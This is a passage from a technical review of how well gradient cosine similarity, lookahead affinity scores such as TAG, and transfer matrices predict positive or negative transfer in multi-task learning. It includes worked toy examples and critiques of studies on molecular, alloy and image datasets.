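The cosine used to measure conflict depends on the number of tasks, because the combined gradient includes the target's own gradient. If K tasks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine between any one of them and their sum is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for 2 tasks, 0.45 for 5, 0.32 for 10 and 0.22 for 20, even though no pair conflicts. Some of the apparent link between conflict and sharpness may therefore be an effect of training on more tasks. The lack of a link between conflict and accuracy is also harder to interpret, because larger sets include more images, and their benefit could offset some harm from conflict. Comparing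 different partners within sets of the same size would separate the effect of conflict from that of set size. Even so, choosing partners for the fish task by this cosine would have missed the best set.

The sharpness of the minima didn't explain transfer either. Mueller and colleagues compared joint training on CIFAR-100 with training each task alone. Joint training lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on fruit and vegetables and by 3.4 on large carnivores, but raised it by 3.9 on large herbivores. All three tasks ended in sharper minima under joint training, and sharpness increased about as much for the carnivores as for the herbivores.

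Another problem with cosines measured late in training is that the gap in test accuracy between joint and solo networks opens early, as the first section described. In some settings it exceeded two standard deviations while the training loss was still over a million times its final value, so conflict near the end of training comes too late to have caused it. Early cosines might predict transfer better, but Mueller and colleagues cite *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) as finding only a partial correlation between early conflict and transfer, and none for late conflict.

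### A stronger link on molecular data

The best evidence in favour of the cosine comes from Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, a preprint on predicting the properties of molecules. It uses Tox21, which records the results of twelve toxicity tests on about 7,800 compounds. For each of the 66 pairs of tests, Zhang and Cheng trained two solo networks and one joint network, with three random seeds each, and calculated:

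benefit = joint AUC − average of the two solo AUCs

AUC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen toxic compound above a randomly chosen harmless one. The correlation between cosine and benefit was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. They also tried several thresholds for deciding which pairs to train together:

| Keep pairs with a cosine of at least | Harmful pairs avoided | Helpful pairs kept |
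|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62% | 91% |
| 0.10 | 77% | 85% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 72% |

This result is much better than the image studies would suggest, but it isn't quite a finding about conflict. Zhang and Cheng report that 97% of task pairs in their toxicity data had positive gradient similarity, so only about two of the 66 pairs conflicted. A rule that rejected only negative cosines would have accepted most of the harmful pairs. The cosine ranked the pairs fairly well, but its sign was nearly useless. A threshold of 0.10 is also unlikely to carry over to another network or batch size, because minibatch noise shrinks every cosine by an amount that depends on both.

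The benefit score averages the two tasks, so it can hide harm to one of them. If joint training raises one test's AUC by 4 points and lowers the other's by 2, the pair scores +1 and counts as helpful. The correlation therefore measures how well the cosine predicts the average effect on a pair, not the effect on a particular target task.

The 66 pairs come from twelve tests, so they are not independent, and the reported p-value of less than 10⁻⁸ overstates the certainty. The thresholds were fitted to the same pairs they classify. The paper's standard procedure averages cosines over the last fifth of training, when joint training has already used most of its compute. Zhang and Cheng recommend measuring at epoch 20 instead, but cosines at that point correlated at 0.73 with the final ones, so they may predict the benefit less well.

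The cosine may have done so much better here because little else differed between the pairs. Every test used the same compounds, the same kind of network and about the same amount of data, so the remaining differences lay mostly in how the labels were related. Related labels could easily raise both the cosine and the benefit. If so, the plain correlation between two tests' labels, which requires no network, might predict the benefit just as well. On Tox21, this label correlation and the gradient cosine correlated at 0.65. Comparing the two as predictors would show whether the gradients add anything.

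### Must the tasks share training examples?

Zhang and Cheng claim that other studies found so little because gradient similarity can reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. They define overlap as the number of compounds measured for both tasks divided by the number measured for either, and conclude that the signal is unreliable below 30% overlap and reliable above 40%. If they are right, gradient cosine similarity is uninformative for any two objectives with separate datasets.

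They argue theoretically that gradients computed on disjoint examples are statistically independent once the parameters are fixed, and so carry no information about the tasks. But only the sampling noise is independent. Each estimate is centred on its own task's true gradient, and the angle between the true gradients is the quantity of interest. If an engineer splits one dataset at random into two halves and treats them as two tasks with the same output layer, the tasks share no examples, yet their true gradients are nearly identical. The measured cosine then approaches 1 as the batches grow, just as the same-task ceiling does. Transfer doesn't require shared examples either. Mueller and colleagues found that training on one half of a set of clothing images raised accuracy on the other half.

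The experimental evidence for the threshold comes from SIDER, a database of the side effects of 1,427 drugs. Zhang and Cheng removed shared compounds step by step and measured the correlation between the gradient cosine and the label correlation. It was 0.79 at full overlap, 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. These figures do not measure transfer. The label correlation also becomes less reliable as the overlap falls, because it can be computed only from shared compounds. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this lower reliability, but admit that they can't fully separate its contribution from the rest.

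The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The text gives correlations above 0.65 for overlaps above 40%, but the value at 40% is 0.53. SIDER's 27 side-effect categories make 351 pairs, but the results table lists 66, the number of pairs in Tox21.

Zhang and Cheng's data on kinases, a family of enzymes that many drugs target, also fit the threshold poorly. Average overlap between the 21 kinases was about 20%, but the correlation between gradient cosine and label correlation was 0.67. They attribute this to the high-overlap pairs, since overlap ranged from 5% to 60%. They may well be right, as one subfamily with about 50% overlap had a correlation of 0.92, although it contains only six pairs. But they tested gradient cosine against transfer only at full overlap, where the correlation was 0.71, so the paper doesn't show how much overlap is needed to predict transfer.

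Multilingual translation offers another counterexample. Each language usually has its own training sentences, so two translation tasks may share none. *Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2021) still found that gradient similarity tracked how closely related the languages were, which counts against a strict need for shared examples. It also found that gradient similarity tracked the model's overall performance, but this is weaker evidence about transfer because overall performance is not the same as a gain over solo training.

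Part of the claim still holds. When two tasks use different inputs, the cosine similarity between their gradients reflects differences between the inputs as well as between the tasks. This is a problem for a chemist who wants to know whether two toxicity tests respond to the same biological mechanism, but it matters less for predicting transfer, which also depends on how different the inputs are.

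### Harm at a cosine near zero

*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) trained networks to predict three properties of alloys. The dataset had 52,388 measurements of electrical resistance, 800 of hardness and 840 of whether the alloy can form a glass-like solid, mostly on different alloys. Joint training reduced R², the share of variation that the network explains, from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistance and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness. The cosine similarity between the gradients of these two tasks was −0.0002, with a spread of ±0.028.

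Kang describes this value as slight conflict and uses it to help explain the harm. But −0.0002 is tiny compared with the spread, and the gradients were perpendicular as far as anyone could tell from it. The cosines between glass formation and the other two properties were also near zero, at 0.002, yet glass formation gained in one respect. A joint network with learned links between tasks detected 72% of the glass-forming alloys, compared with 62% for the solo network. Near-zero cosines thus accompanied both harm and benefit. (The paper's abstract gives angles of 66 to 75 degrees between gradients, which would mean cosines of about 0.26 to 0.41. Those would indicate agreement, and they don't match the measured values.)

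The near-zero cosine does not establish that the true gradients were perpendicular. Training used batches of 32, and hardness measurements made up about 1.5% of the pooled training set. If the batches were drawn at random, a typical one had at most one hardness measurement. A gradient from a single alloy is extremely noisy, and this noise would push the cosine towards zero whatever the true angle. The study does show that routine cosine measurements can miss substantial harm.

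### Removing the conflict

If gradient conflict causes negative transfer, then removing the conflict should reduce it. Multi-task optimisers provide a way to run that experiment. One of the best known is PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). When the dot product of two task gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

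new g_A = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

It applies the same formula to g_B, using the original g_A, and then adds the two new gradients. With more than two tasks, it repeats the projection for each of the other tasks in random order. If the dot product is zero or positive, it leaves the gradients unchanged.

In the two-parameter example, the gradients at (0.5, 0) are (−0.5, −1) for A and (−0.5, 1) for B, which sum to (−1, 0). PCGrad changes them to (−0.8, −0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4), which sum to (−1.6, 0), so it takes a longer step in the same direction. At (1, 0) the gradients are exactly opposed, and the projection reduces both to zero. PCGrad therefore stops at the same point as ordinary joint training but reaches it faster.

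Yu and colleagues attributed the harm to three conditions occurring together: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the step. Because of the curvature, the step improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than their slopes predict. The cosine measures only the first condition, so even on the theory behind PCGrad it should be an incomplete predictor of harm.

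The best-known re-tests found little benefit from specialised multi-task optimisers. Kurin and colleagues compared several of them with training on the plain sum of losses, using ordinary regularisation for both, and found that the plain sum matched or beat them. Xin and colleagues varied the task weights and found that weighted sums could reach every trade-off between tasks that the optimisers reached. Under-tuned baselines may therefore explain much of the optimisers' earlier advantage. Kurin and colleagues also argued that many of the optimisers act partly as regularisers, so a real improvement from one of them would not prove that gradient conflict had been the problem.

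Mueller and colleagues tested PCGrad and two other optimisers, MGDA and GradNorm, on clothing images, CIFAR-100 and street scenes. Most tasks did about as well as with the plain sum. PCGrad made a significant difference to four of the CIFAR-100 tasks. On all four, it reached a higher minimum training loss but a flatter minimum. Test performance improved on some of these tasks and got worse on others. A better fit to the training data therefore can't explain PCGrad's effects on generalisation.

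Kang's results on alloys are more favourable. PCGrad raised R² for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855, slightly above the single-task network's 0.832, and Kang takes this as confirmation that gradient conflict caused the harm. The measured cosines make that interpretation hard to support. At a cosine of −0.028, the projection removes less than 3% of each gradient's length. This could matter to hardness only if the resistance gradient were many times longer than the hardness gradient, and the harm would then come mainly from that difference in length.

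Two other results point the same way. PCGrad lowered R² for resistance from 0.874 to 0.852, so it improved one task at the expense of the other, as changing the task weights might. GradNorm, which adjusts the sizes of the gradients but not their directions, improved all three tasks when Kang combined it with a method that gives more weight to rare values. But these comparisons are fragile. The hardness test set has 120 alloys, and R² for hardness varied by about 0.08 between random seeds in the main experiment. Two supposedly different loss functions also produced identical scores to three decimal places on every task, which suggests a fault in the code.

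All these tests use the cosine, and none compares sign agreement with the held-out gain, so they give no reason to trust sign agreement more than the cosine. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from GradDrop, which masks gradients according to their signs. Royer and colleagues include GradDrop and PCGrad among the gradient-based methods that often perform no better than a plain average of the losses.

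### Why fitting and transfer come apart

A small change to the two-parameter example shows how conflict that worsens the fit to the training data can still improve results on new data. Suppose that A's training set is small and unrepresentative, so that the best value of y is 1 on the training data but 0.6 on new data:

held-out loss A = 0.5 + ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 0.6)²]

B pulls y downwards, and its weight determines how far.

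| Training | End point | Training loss A | Held-out loss A | Final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.58 | – |
| With B at weight 0.25 | (1, 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.50 | −1 |
| With B at weight 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.68 | −1 |

The gradients are completely opposed at the end of both joint runs. At a weight of 0.25 the conflict helps A by stopping y from overfitting, but at a weight of 1 it moves y too far. The cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. B acts like weight decay here, and something similar seems to happen in practice. Royer and colleagues found that joint networks that beat solo ones on test data generally did not beat them on training data, and the researchers describe the choice of task weights as a form of regularisation.

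The amount of data matters as well. Consider the simplest possible task, estimating an average from n noisy measurements with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 1/n. Now add m measurements from a partner task whose true average is different, and estimate a single shared average from all of them:

expected squared error = 1/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² × (gap between the averages)²

The first term shrinks as the amount of data grows. The second is the bias from using the wrong task's data. The squared gap is fixed at 0.15 throughout the table.

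| Target measurements | Partner measurements | Error alone | Error with partner | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.088 | Helps |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.148 | Harms |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.038 | Harms |

Every row has the same two tasks, so their true gradients at any given value of the estimate are the same across rows. Comparing those gradients cannot predict that the partner task helps in the first row and harms in the others.

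Kang's alloy experiments show a similar pattern. Hardness predictions reached an R² of 0.866 when the network also trained on 5,000 resistance measurements, but only 0.668 when it trained on all 52,388. It is unclear whether the 5,000 measurements helped, because training on hardness alone gave 0.832 in one experiment and 0.868 in another. The full set clearly made predictions worse than either of those baselines.

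A partner task also changes the mix of inputs the network learns from. Jiang and colleagues estimated the mismatch between training and test data from how unsure the network was on the test images. For paintings, raising the weight on the partner task first reduced the mismatch and then increased it, and the gain went from positive to negative. For quick drawings, the mismatch grew from the start and the gain was negative throughout. Confidence is only a rough guide to mismatch, and these are only two target tasks, but the pattern makes sense because photographs and paintings have more in common with each other than with quick drawings.

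This led them to ForkMerge, a training method that relies on validation results instead of gradients. It makes two copies of the network and trains one on the target task alone and the other on both tasks. After a set number of steps, it blends their parameters in whatever proportion performs best on the target's validation data, then repeats the process from the blended network. If the partner task only harms the target task, the best proportion for the jointly trained copy is zero.

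Network size also affects transfer in a way that the cosine doesn't capture. Royer and colleagues trained pairs of tasks in networks of different depths and widths and compared each joint network with solo networks of the same size. The gain from joint training tended to increase with size. For photographs paired with sketches, joint training harmed smaller networks and helped larger ones. Gradient conflict barely changed with network size or task weights, so it can't predict this change from harm to benefit.

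*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) analyses a linear network in which all the tasks share a single layer of units, and each task has its own output weights and predicts one number. If there are at least as many shared units as tasks, the layer can devote one unit to the solution each task would reach if trained alone, so joint training need not help or harm any of them. With fewer units than tasks, some tasks have to share units, and the effect of joint training depends on how well their data align.

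Gradients in such a network can conflict even when the tasks are identical. If two copies of one task have separate random output weights, and the network's initial predictions are close to zero, both copies start with nearly the same errors. The cosine between their gradients on the shared layer is then approximately the cosine between their output weights, so it starts near −1 if those weights point in opposite directions. Training can still align the output weights, allowing both copies to reach the same solution as a network trained on one of them. When tasks have separate output layers, a strongly negative cosine at the start of training may therefore reflect only how the network was initialised.

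## What do lookahead affinity scores add?

A lookahead score measures the effect of a real trial step, which the dot product only estimates. The score therefore depends on the step size and the curvature of the loss, neither of which affects the gradient cosine. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known lookahead score in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, as part of Task Affinity Grouping (TAG), a method for deciding which tasks should share a network.

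### How TAG works

1. Train one network on all the tasks together.
2. Every few steps, save the shared parameters and make a trial update to them with task i's gradient alone. Leave the output layers as they are.
3. Compute every other task's loss again on the same batch of examples. The affinity of i on j is 1 − (j's loss after the update / j's loss before it).
4. Restore the saved parameters, repeat the trial for each of the other tasks, and then continue ordinary joint training.
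5. Average each affinity over the whole run.
6. Use the averages to divide the tasks into groups, and train a new network on each group.

An affinity of 0.02 means one training step on task i lowers task j's loss by 2%, and a negative affinity means the step raises it.

The engineer first sets the maximum number of networks. For a group of three or more tasks, TAG estimates the group's effect on each task by averaging the other members' affinities on that task. It then uses branch and bound to find the set of groups with the highest total affinity on the tasks, dropping a partial set once it can't beat the best complete set found so far. A task can be included in a group solely because it helps the other tasks, while a different network supplies its predictions.

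### Direction and scale

Unlike cosine similarity, lookahead affinity is usually asymmetric. The affinity of i on j measures how a step on i changes j's loss, and the affinity of j on i measures the reverse. For small steps, the two scores are η(g_i · g_j)/L_j and η(g_i · g_j)/L_i, where η is the learning rate and L is a task's current loss, so they differ only because the losses differ. If L_j is a tenth of L_i, the score on j is ten times as large. The scores have the same sign at any given step, so a single small step can't show that i helps j while j harms i. Showing that would take a step long enough for curvature to matter.

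Dividing by j's loss makes the score independent of that loss's units, so multiplying loss j by ten leaves the score unchanged. Multiplying loss i by ten makes a plain gradient step for i ten times as long, and the score grows roughly in proportion. Adding a constant to loss j also changes the score. In the two-parameter example, neither loss can fall below 0.5. Subtracting this minimum would leave the gradients unchanged but double the affinity at (1, 0), from −10.5% to −21%.

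### The curvature term

Expanding the score one order further shows what a trial step measures that a dot product misses:

affinity of i on j ≈ [η(g_i · g_j) − ½η²(g_i · H_j g_i)] / L_j

H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of j's loss, as before. If that loss curves upwards along i's step, the second term lowers the score.

At the start of the two-parameter example, the first term is zero, but at a learning rate of 0.1 the curvature term makes A's affinity on B equal to 1 − 1.51/1.50, or about −0.007. The score falls further as joint training continues.

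| Point in joint training | Gradient cosine | Affinity of A on B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.7% |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.6 | −7.2% |
| (1, 0) | −1 | −10.5% |

Minibatch noise shrinks the cosine towards zero, but not the affinity score, because the score doesn't divide by the gradient lengths. Noise does lengthen the trial step, though, and the curvature term grows with the square of that length. If the noise in A's gradient had nine times the squared length of the true gradient, the average affinity at (0, 0) would be about −0.067 instead of −0.007. A noisy partner task therefore looks more harmful than a less noisy one with the same true gradient. TAG also uses one batch for both the step and the test, so it has the same shared-batch problem as the cosine.

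An earlier version of the work, *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (2020), gives some evidence that curvature matters in real networks. Fifty, Amid and colleagues trained a network to identify two overlapping pictures of clothes, one on the left and one on the right. At some steps, an update for the left picture alone lowered both losses more than an update for the two together. They suspect that the right picture's loss curved sharply along its own gradient, which made the combined step less effective. To compute the score, then called transference, they also updated j's output layer before measuring j's loss, so a partner task with no effect could get a positive score. The 2021 version corrected this by holding the output layer fixed.

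### The guarantee and its conditions

A higher affinity ought to mean a better partner, but Fifty and colleagues show that this can fail even for one step on a simple loss. Their counterexample has a target task a with this loss:

loss a = ½(x² + 10y²)

Training starts at (−2, −1), where the loss is 7. A step for task b lowers it to 6.96 and a step for task c lowers it to 6.98, so b has the higher affinity. Yet a joint step for a and b gives 6.09, while a joint step for a and c gives 6.07. (The appendix states a learning rate of 0.09, but these losses follow from 0.009.)

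The order changes because the steps for a and b move y in the same direction. Task b helps by moving y, along which the loss is steep, but after a's step the slope is smaller, so b's step reduces the loss by less. TAG tests b's step on its own, so its scores don't reflect this interaction.

They then prove that the ranking holds under certain conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount α in every direction, and its curvature must never exceed β. The learning rate can be at most 1/β, and the three gradients must have equal length. The last condition concerns the less favoured partner, c:

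cosine of g_a and g_c ≤ (η/4) × αβ/(β − α) − 1

This condition is very strict, although the paper calls it mild. With the largest permitted learning rate, 1/β, and a condition number, β/α, of 10, as in the counterexample, the cosine must be at most about −0.97, so c's gradient must point almost exactly opposite to a's. A smaller learning rate makes the limit even stricter. The condition holds for every possible c only if the condition number is at most 1.125, which means that the loss curves almost equally in all directions. Neural network losses are not convex, and their curvature usually varies far more than that.

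The proof also contains an error. Its last rearrangement drops the term −(ηβ/2)|g_b|². With the term restored, and with β larger than α, the condition becomes:

cosine of g_a and g_c ≤ ηβ/2 − 3/2

Since η is at most 1/β, the right-hand side is at most −1. The argument therefore covers only a partner whose gradient is exactly opposite to a's, and only for a single step, so support for TAG has to come from experiments.

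### Results on faces and indoor scenes

Fifty and colleagues tested TAG on nine yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on five tasks in Taskonomy, a large set of indoor scenes. They compared its task groups with random groups, groups chosen by gradient cosine, and groups chosen by the method of Standley and colleagues, which trains a network on every pair of tasks and uses the results to predict how larger groups will perform.

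The paper's main result is on Taskonomy, where it reports that TAG's groups had a test loss 10.0% below that of one network trained on all five tasks and 9.5% below that of random groups. TAG found its groups 11.6 times faster than the pairwise method, which needed 2,008 more GPU-hours. The totals in the appendix give a slightly larger improvement over joint training, of 11% to 12%.

Most of that improvement came from not training all five tasks together. Five solo networks had a loss 10.0% below the joint network's. TAG's two-network grouping was 1.1% better than the solo networks, and its three-network grouping was 1.9% better. Matching five networks with two or three is useful when memory is limited, but these are single runs, and margins of 1% or 2% could be chance.

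On Taskonomy, TAG's trial steps also did not improve test loss over gradient cosine. The two methods had identical losses with two networks and with three, and TAG's only advantage was that it used 140 fewer GPU-hours. Pairwise training had a higher loss than TAG with two networks (0.540 against 0.529) but a clearly lower one with three (0.492 against 0.525).

TAG did better than cosine on CelebA, but by uneven margins. Its total error over the nine attributes was lower by 0.20 percentage points with two networks, 1.11 with three and 0.02 with four. A single attribute accounted for 0.77 of the 1.11 points. Training all nine attributes jointly gave a total error of 50.00, compared with 49.49 to 49.66 for TAG's groups and 48.57 to 49.37 for the best possible groups. TAG achieved about half of the possible improvement with two networks and about a third with four. The best possible groups were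 selected using the test results, so their low error is partly due to luck.

### Choosing a single partner

TAG was also tested more directly, on picking the best partner for each of nine CelebA attributes. It picked the best partner for two attributes, the worst for one, and for another a partner no better than the average random choice. On average, accuracy was 1.8% higher with TAG's partners than with random ones, and 2.9% higher with the best partners than with random ones.

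Fifty and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the improvement from the partner TAG chose and the improvement from the best partner. This figure depends heavily on one attribute, for which TAG chose the best partner and the gain was over 8%. Without that attribute, the correlation falls to about 0.63. The correlation is also across attributes, so it doesn't show that affinity correctly ranks the partners of any one attribute.

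The attribute with the worst choice had almost equal affinities from all its partners. Their normalised scores differed by only 0.04, while the next smallest spread for any attribute was 0.16. So when the spread is narrow, the ranking may be meaningless.

### Measurement choices

Further tests on CelebA varied how often TAG takes its measurements. Measuring every ten steps instead of every step made the run about three times as fast and gave the same result, a 5.13% improvement over random groups on the paper's combined measure. The improvement fell to 3.73% when TAG measured every 50 steps and to 2.06% when it measured every 100.

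Measurements from only part of the run also did worse. The advantage was 3.67% for the first quarter of training, 4.31% for the middle quarter and 4.02% for the last. In the first steps of training, every task helped every other by a similar amount, perhaps because they all needed the same general features of a face, but later some partners overtook others.

Replacing the training loss with the validation loss made almost no difference. The two sets of affinities had a correlation of 0.98, and the groups they produced had average total errors of 49.574 and 49.576. Fifty and colleagues take this as a sign that the score implicitly measures generalisation. A simpler explanation is that one training step on another task has nearly the same average effect on any two batches drawn from the same source. Poor generalisation builds up over many steps, so a one-step test on validation data may not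 detect it either.

The training-loss version also can't compare task j's affinity on itself with its partners' affinities on it, because a step for j lowers j's own loss on that batch partly by fitting the batch's peculiarities. TAG therefore leaves out self-affinity and never assigns a task to a network of its own. This means an engineer can't use this version to find out whether every available partner harms a task. Using validation data would remove the restriction but would be somewhat slower.

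The best grouping also depended on the training settings. Fifty and colleagues trained all 511 possible groups at the usual settings, with half the batch size, and with double the learning rate. When they applied the groups that were best at half the batch size to the usual settings, accuracy was 0.25% to 1.87% below the best possible. With the groups that were best at double the learning rate, it was 1.22% to 3.21% below. Some of this shortfall may be chance, because picking the best of so many results favours groups that were lucky in one setting. If the effect is real, affinity between two tasks also depends on how they are trained, and scores measured with one set of training settings may not carry over to another.

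### A second test of the same groups

Wang, Pan and Yu (2024), in *Towards Principled Task Grouping for Multi-Task Learning*, trained new networks on the CelebA groups published in the TAG paper and got much less favourable results.

| Total error on CelebA | 2 networks | 3 networks | 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAG's groups, original paper | 49.66 | 49.52 | 49.49 |
| TAG's groups, new networks | 51.04 | 49.90 | 49.60 |
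| Gradient-cosine groups, new networks | 50.28 | 50.95 | 49.75 |
| Pairwise-training groups, new networks | 49.60 | 49.72 | 49.85 |
| Random groups, new networks | 49.99 | 49.88 | 50.49 |

In the new networks, TAG's groups did worse than random groups with a budget of two networks, about the same with three and better with four. Averaged over the three budgets, they did no better than random. This shows that little of a one-point advantage may survive a change of code and hardware. It doesn't show that TAG would fail if run from the start, because Wang and colleagues reused the published groups instead of measuring affinities in their own set-up. They were also promoting a rival method.

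On seven series of electricity measurements, TAG's groups were indistinguishable from random ones. TAG did clearly better on six route-planning problems, such as the travelling salesman problem with 20 or 50 stops. With three groups, the solutions' total gap from the optimum was 2.77%, against 3.24% for random groups and 2.88% for training each problem alone. TAG had paired the small and large versions of each problem, a choice most people would have made without any measurement.

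### Comparing a joint step with a solo step

Wang and colleagues changed what the score compares. TAG compares j's loss after a step for i with its loss before the step. Their score compares two possible next steps for j:

transfer gain = 1 − (j's loss after a joint step for i and j) / (j's loss after a solo step for j)

The transfer gain is the joint-training gain from the first section, measured after one step and divided by the solo loss. In the two-parameter example, one joint step from (0, 0) takes B's loss to 1.32 and one solo step takes it to 1.31, so the transfer gain is −0.8%. The score includes the interaction that caused TAG's error in the counterexample, and it correctly ranks c above b there. With nine tasks, each measurement needs 171 forward passes through the network instead of 90, but no additional backward passes, which take more compute than forward passes.

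Wang and colleagues present the score as free of assumptions. If i has a higher transfer gain on j than k has, then training with i lowers j's loss more than training with k does. This is true by definition, but only for the step at which the gain is measured.

Their second result is meant to justify estimating a group's effect as the average of its pairwise effects. They prove that the two differ by at most η(1 + |A|)L²/C, where |A| is the number of partners, L is an upper limit on gradient length and C is the smallest loss. But each pairwise score is at most ηL²/C in size, and the group's score is at most |A| times that. The bound follows from these limits alone, so it would hold even if the group's score were unrelated to the pairwise scores. For small steps on a plain sum of losses, the effects of several partners add up, so two partners that each lower a loss by 1% lower it by about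 2% together, while averaging their effects gives only 1%.

In their experiments, this score produced better CelebA groups than TAG's published ones, with total errors of 49.33 to 49.53. It also beat TAG's score when both used the same search method. In the frequency tests, the advantage over random groups was 3.50% when measuring at every step, 5.13% at every 50 steps, 1.83% at every 100 and 3.06% at every 200. A real effect of frequency is unlikely to rise, fall and rise again, so a difference of a point or two between groupings may be noise, and many of the differences in TAG's own tests are no larger than that.

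### Proximal affinity

Trial updates are expensive because the program has to undo each one. Ayman and colleagues avoid them by computing the first-order term from gradients that training already produces, while Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, measure the updates that training actually makes. They keep a single network and change the groups as it learns. For each batch, the network takes one step for the first group, then one for the second, and so on. After each step the program recomputes the losses:

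proximal affinity of group G on k = 1 − (k's loss after G's step / k's loss before it)

If k belongs to G, the step also updates k's output layer. A running average tracks the scores. Tasks with positive affinity in both directions go into the same group.

For a task outside the group, this score is TAG's score with a group in place of a single partner. For a task inside the group, the score combines the partners' effect with the effect of the task's own update, which is usually positive. So the method separates two grouped tasks only when the harm to one of them outweighs what it gains from its own update.

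In the two-parameter example, this can make the same two tasks look compatible or incompatible, depending on how the method grouped them before. If A and B start in separate groups, as the method prescribes, the first step for A has an affinity of −0.7% on B, so the method keeps them apart. If they had started together, the first joint step would have lowered both losses by 12%, and the score would have stayed positive until it declined to zero at (1, 0), where the two gradients cancel.

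On eleven Taskonomy tasks, plain joint training scored 8.65% worse than solo training, and Jeong and Yoon's method cut this deficit to 1.42%. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on affinity. Updating on one task at a time, without grouping, cut the deficit to 2.48%, with a spread of 0.65 points between runs. These separate updates mean several optimiser steps per batch instead of one, which may explain part of the benefit.

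The theory behind the method assumes very small steps, for which ranking partners by affinity is the same as ranking them by dot product. The theorems therefore leave out the curvature that a lookahead score was meant to capture. Proximal affinities also tended to fall during training, which Jeong and Yoon interpret as growing competition between tasks. Within a group, some of this fall would happen even without competition, because each task's progress slows as it nears its minimum.

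### From one step to a whole run

Each of these scores averages the effect of single steps over training, and that average is used to predict the result of the whole run. But joint and solo training follow different paths, so a trial step from the joint path does not show where the solo path would have ended. In one benchmark, covered in a later section, lookahead scores failed to predict the measured gains.

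In the two-parameter example, the affinity of A on B has the right sign, but its size is almost no guide to how much joint training harms B. The average affinity is −0.07 over the first ten steps of joint training and −0.10 over the first hundred, while B's gain over the full run, divided by the solo loss, is −100%. Halving the learning rate would roughly halve the late affinities, but joint training would still end at (1, 0) with the same losses.

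The sign can also be wrong. Suppose the partner is an exact copy of B, with the same data and labels. Its first step lowers B's loss by 12.7%, so TAG would give it a high score as a partner. But training on B twice ends at (1, −1), the same point as training on B once, so the true gain is zero.

The opposite error occurs in the earlier variation where B, at a weight of 0.25, keeps A from overfitting. Even an engineer who measures affinity on held-out data would wrongly reject B, because the average score over the run is negative. A trial step for B at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers A's held-out loss by only 2.5% at the start and raises it from the third measurement onwards.

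## What does a matrix of trained task pairs reveal?

A transfer matrix records results from fully trained networks instead of single-step scores. Each row is a partner task and each column is a target task. The two ways to build such a matrix measure different things.

### Sequential transfer and joint training

A sequential matrix records how well a network trained on one task adapts to another. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) built one for 26 vision tasks, using the indoor scenes that later studies adopted. They trained a network on each source task, froze its encoder, and trained a readout to solve the target task from the encoder's output. The readout was shallow and learned from at most 16,000 images, compared with 120,000 for the original network, so it could do well only if the encoder made the relevant information easy to extract.

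Losses for different tasks have different units, so for each target task, Zamir and colleagues counted the share of test images on which source i gave a better result than source j. If source i did better on 80% of the images and source j on 20%, the ratio is 4. The principal eigenvector of the table of ratios gives each source a score for that target, with the scores scaled to add up to 1. With only those two sources, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.2. The scores rank the sources, but they are all positive, so they can't show that a source does harm. To check for harm, the researchers separately measured the share of images on which the transferred network did better than one trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

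A joint-training matrix is built from networks that each learn two tasks at once. Standley and colleagues trained one network on each pair of tasks, using the plain average of the two losses, and reported each task's percentage gain or loss relative to a network half the size trained on that task alone. Each joint run fills two cells because it measures the effect of task A on task B and of B on A.

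The two kinds of matrix give very different results in the two-parameter example. If the network trains on A and then on B alone, it ends at (1, −1), where B's loss is 0.5, the same as without training on A. If the parameters stay frozen at A's solution, as in *Taskonomy*, B's loss is 2.5, because the example has no readout to adapt. Joint training gives B a loss of 1.0. Only the joint figure reflects a compromise between the tasks, because in sequential training they never compete for the parameters at the same time.

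### Does one matrix predict the other?

Standley and colleagues compared their joint-training results with the *Taskonomy* transfer scores for the same tasks. They averaged the two directions for each pair, leaving ten values per matrix. The correlation was −0.12, and in three other settings it was −0.14, −0.24 and −0.15. Depth estimation and surface orientation had the highest transfer score of the ten pairs, yet joint training made them 0.5% worse on average. Surface orientation and edge detection did best when trained together, but had the second-lowest transfer score.

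With only ten pairs, a coefficient of −0.12 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.55, and three of the four settings reuse the same five tasks. The coefficient also depends heavily on one pair, segmentation (labelling every pixel by object type) with edge detection, and would be −0.54 without it. The data are evidence against a strong positive relationship but don't rule out a moderate one. They don't justify using a sequential matrix to choose tasks for joint training without checking it first.

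### Asymmetry, network size and data

The joint matrices are far from symmetric. In the smaller of two networks, edge detection did 34.6% worse when trained with segmentation, while segmentation did 3.1% better. Predicting surface orientation helped the other task in 15 of the 16 networks that included it, but the surface orientation predictions usually got worse. A score with one value per pair, such as the gradient cosine, can't show this asymmetry.

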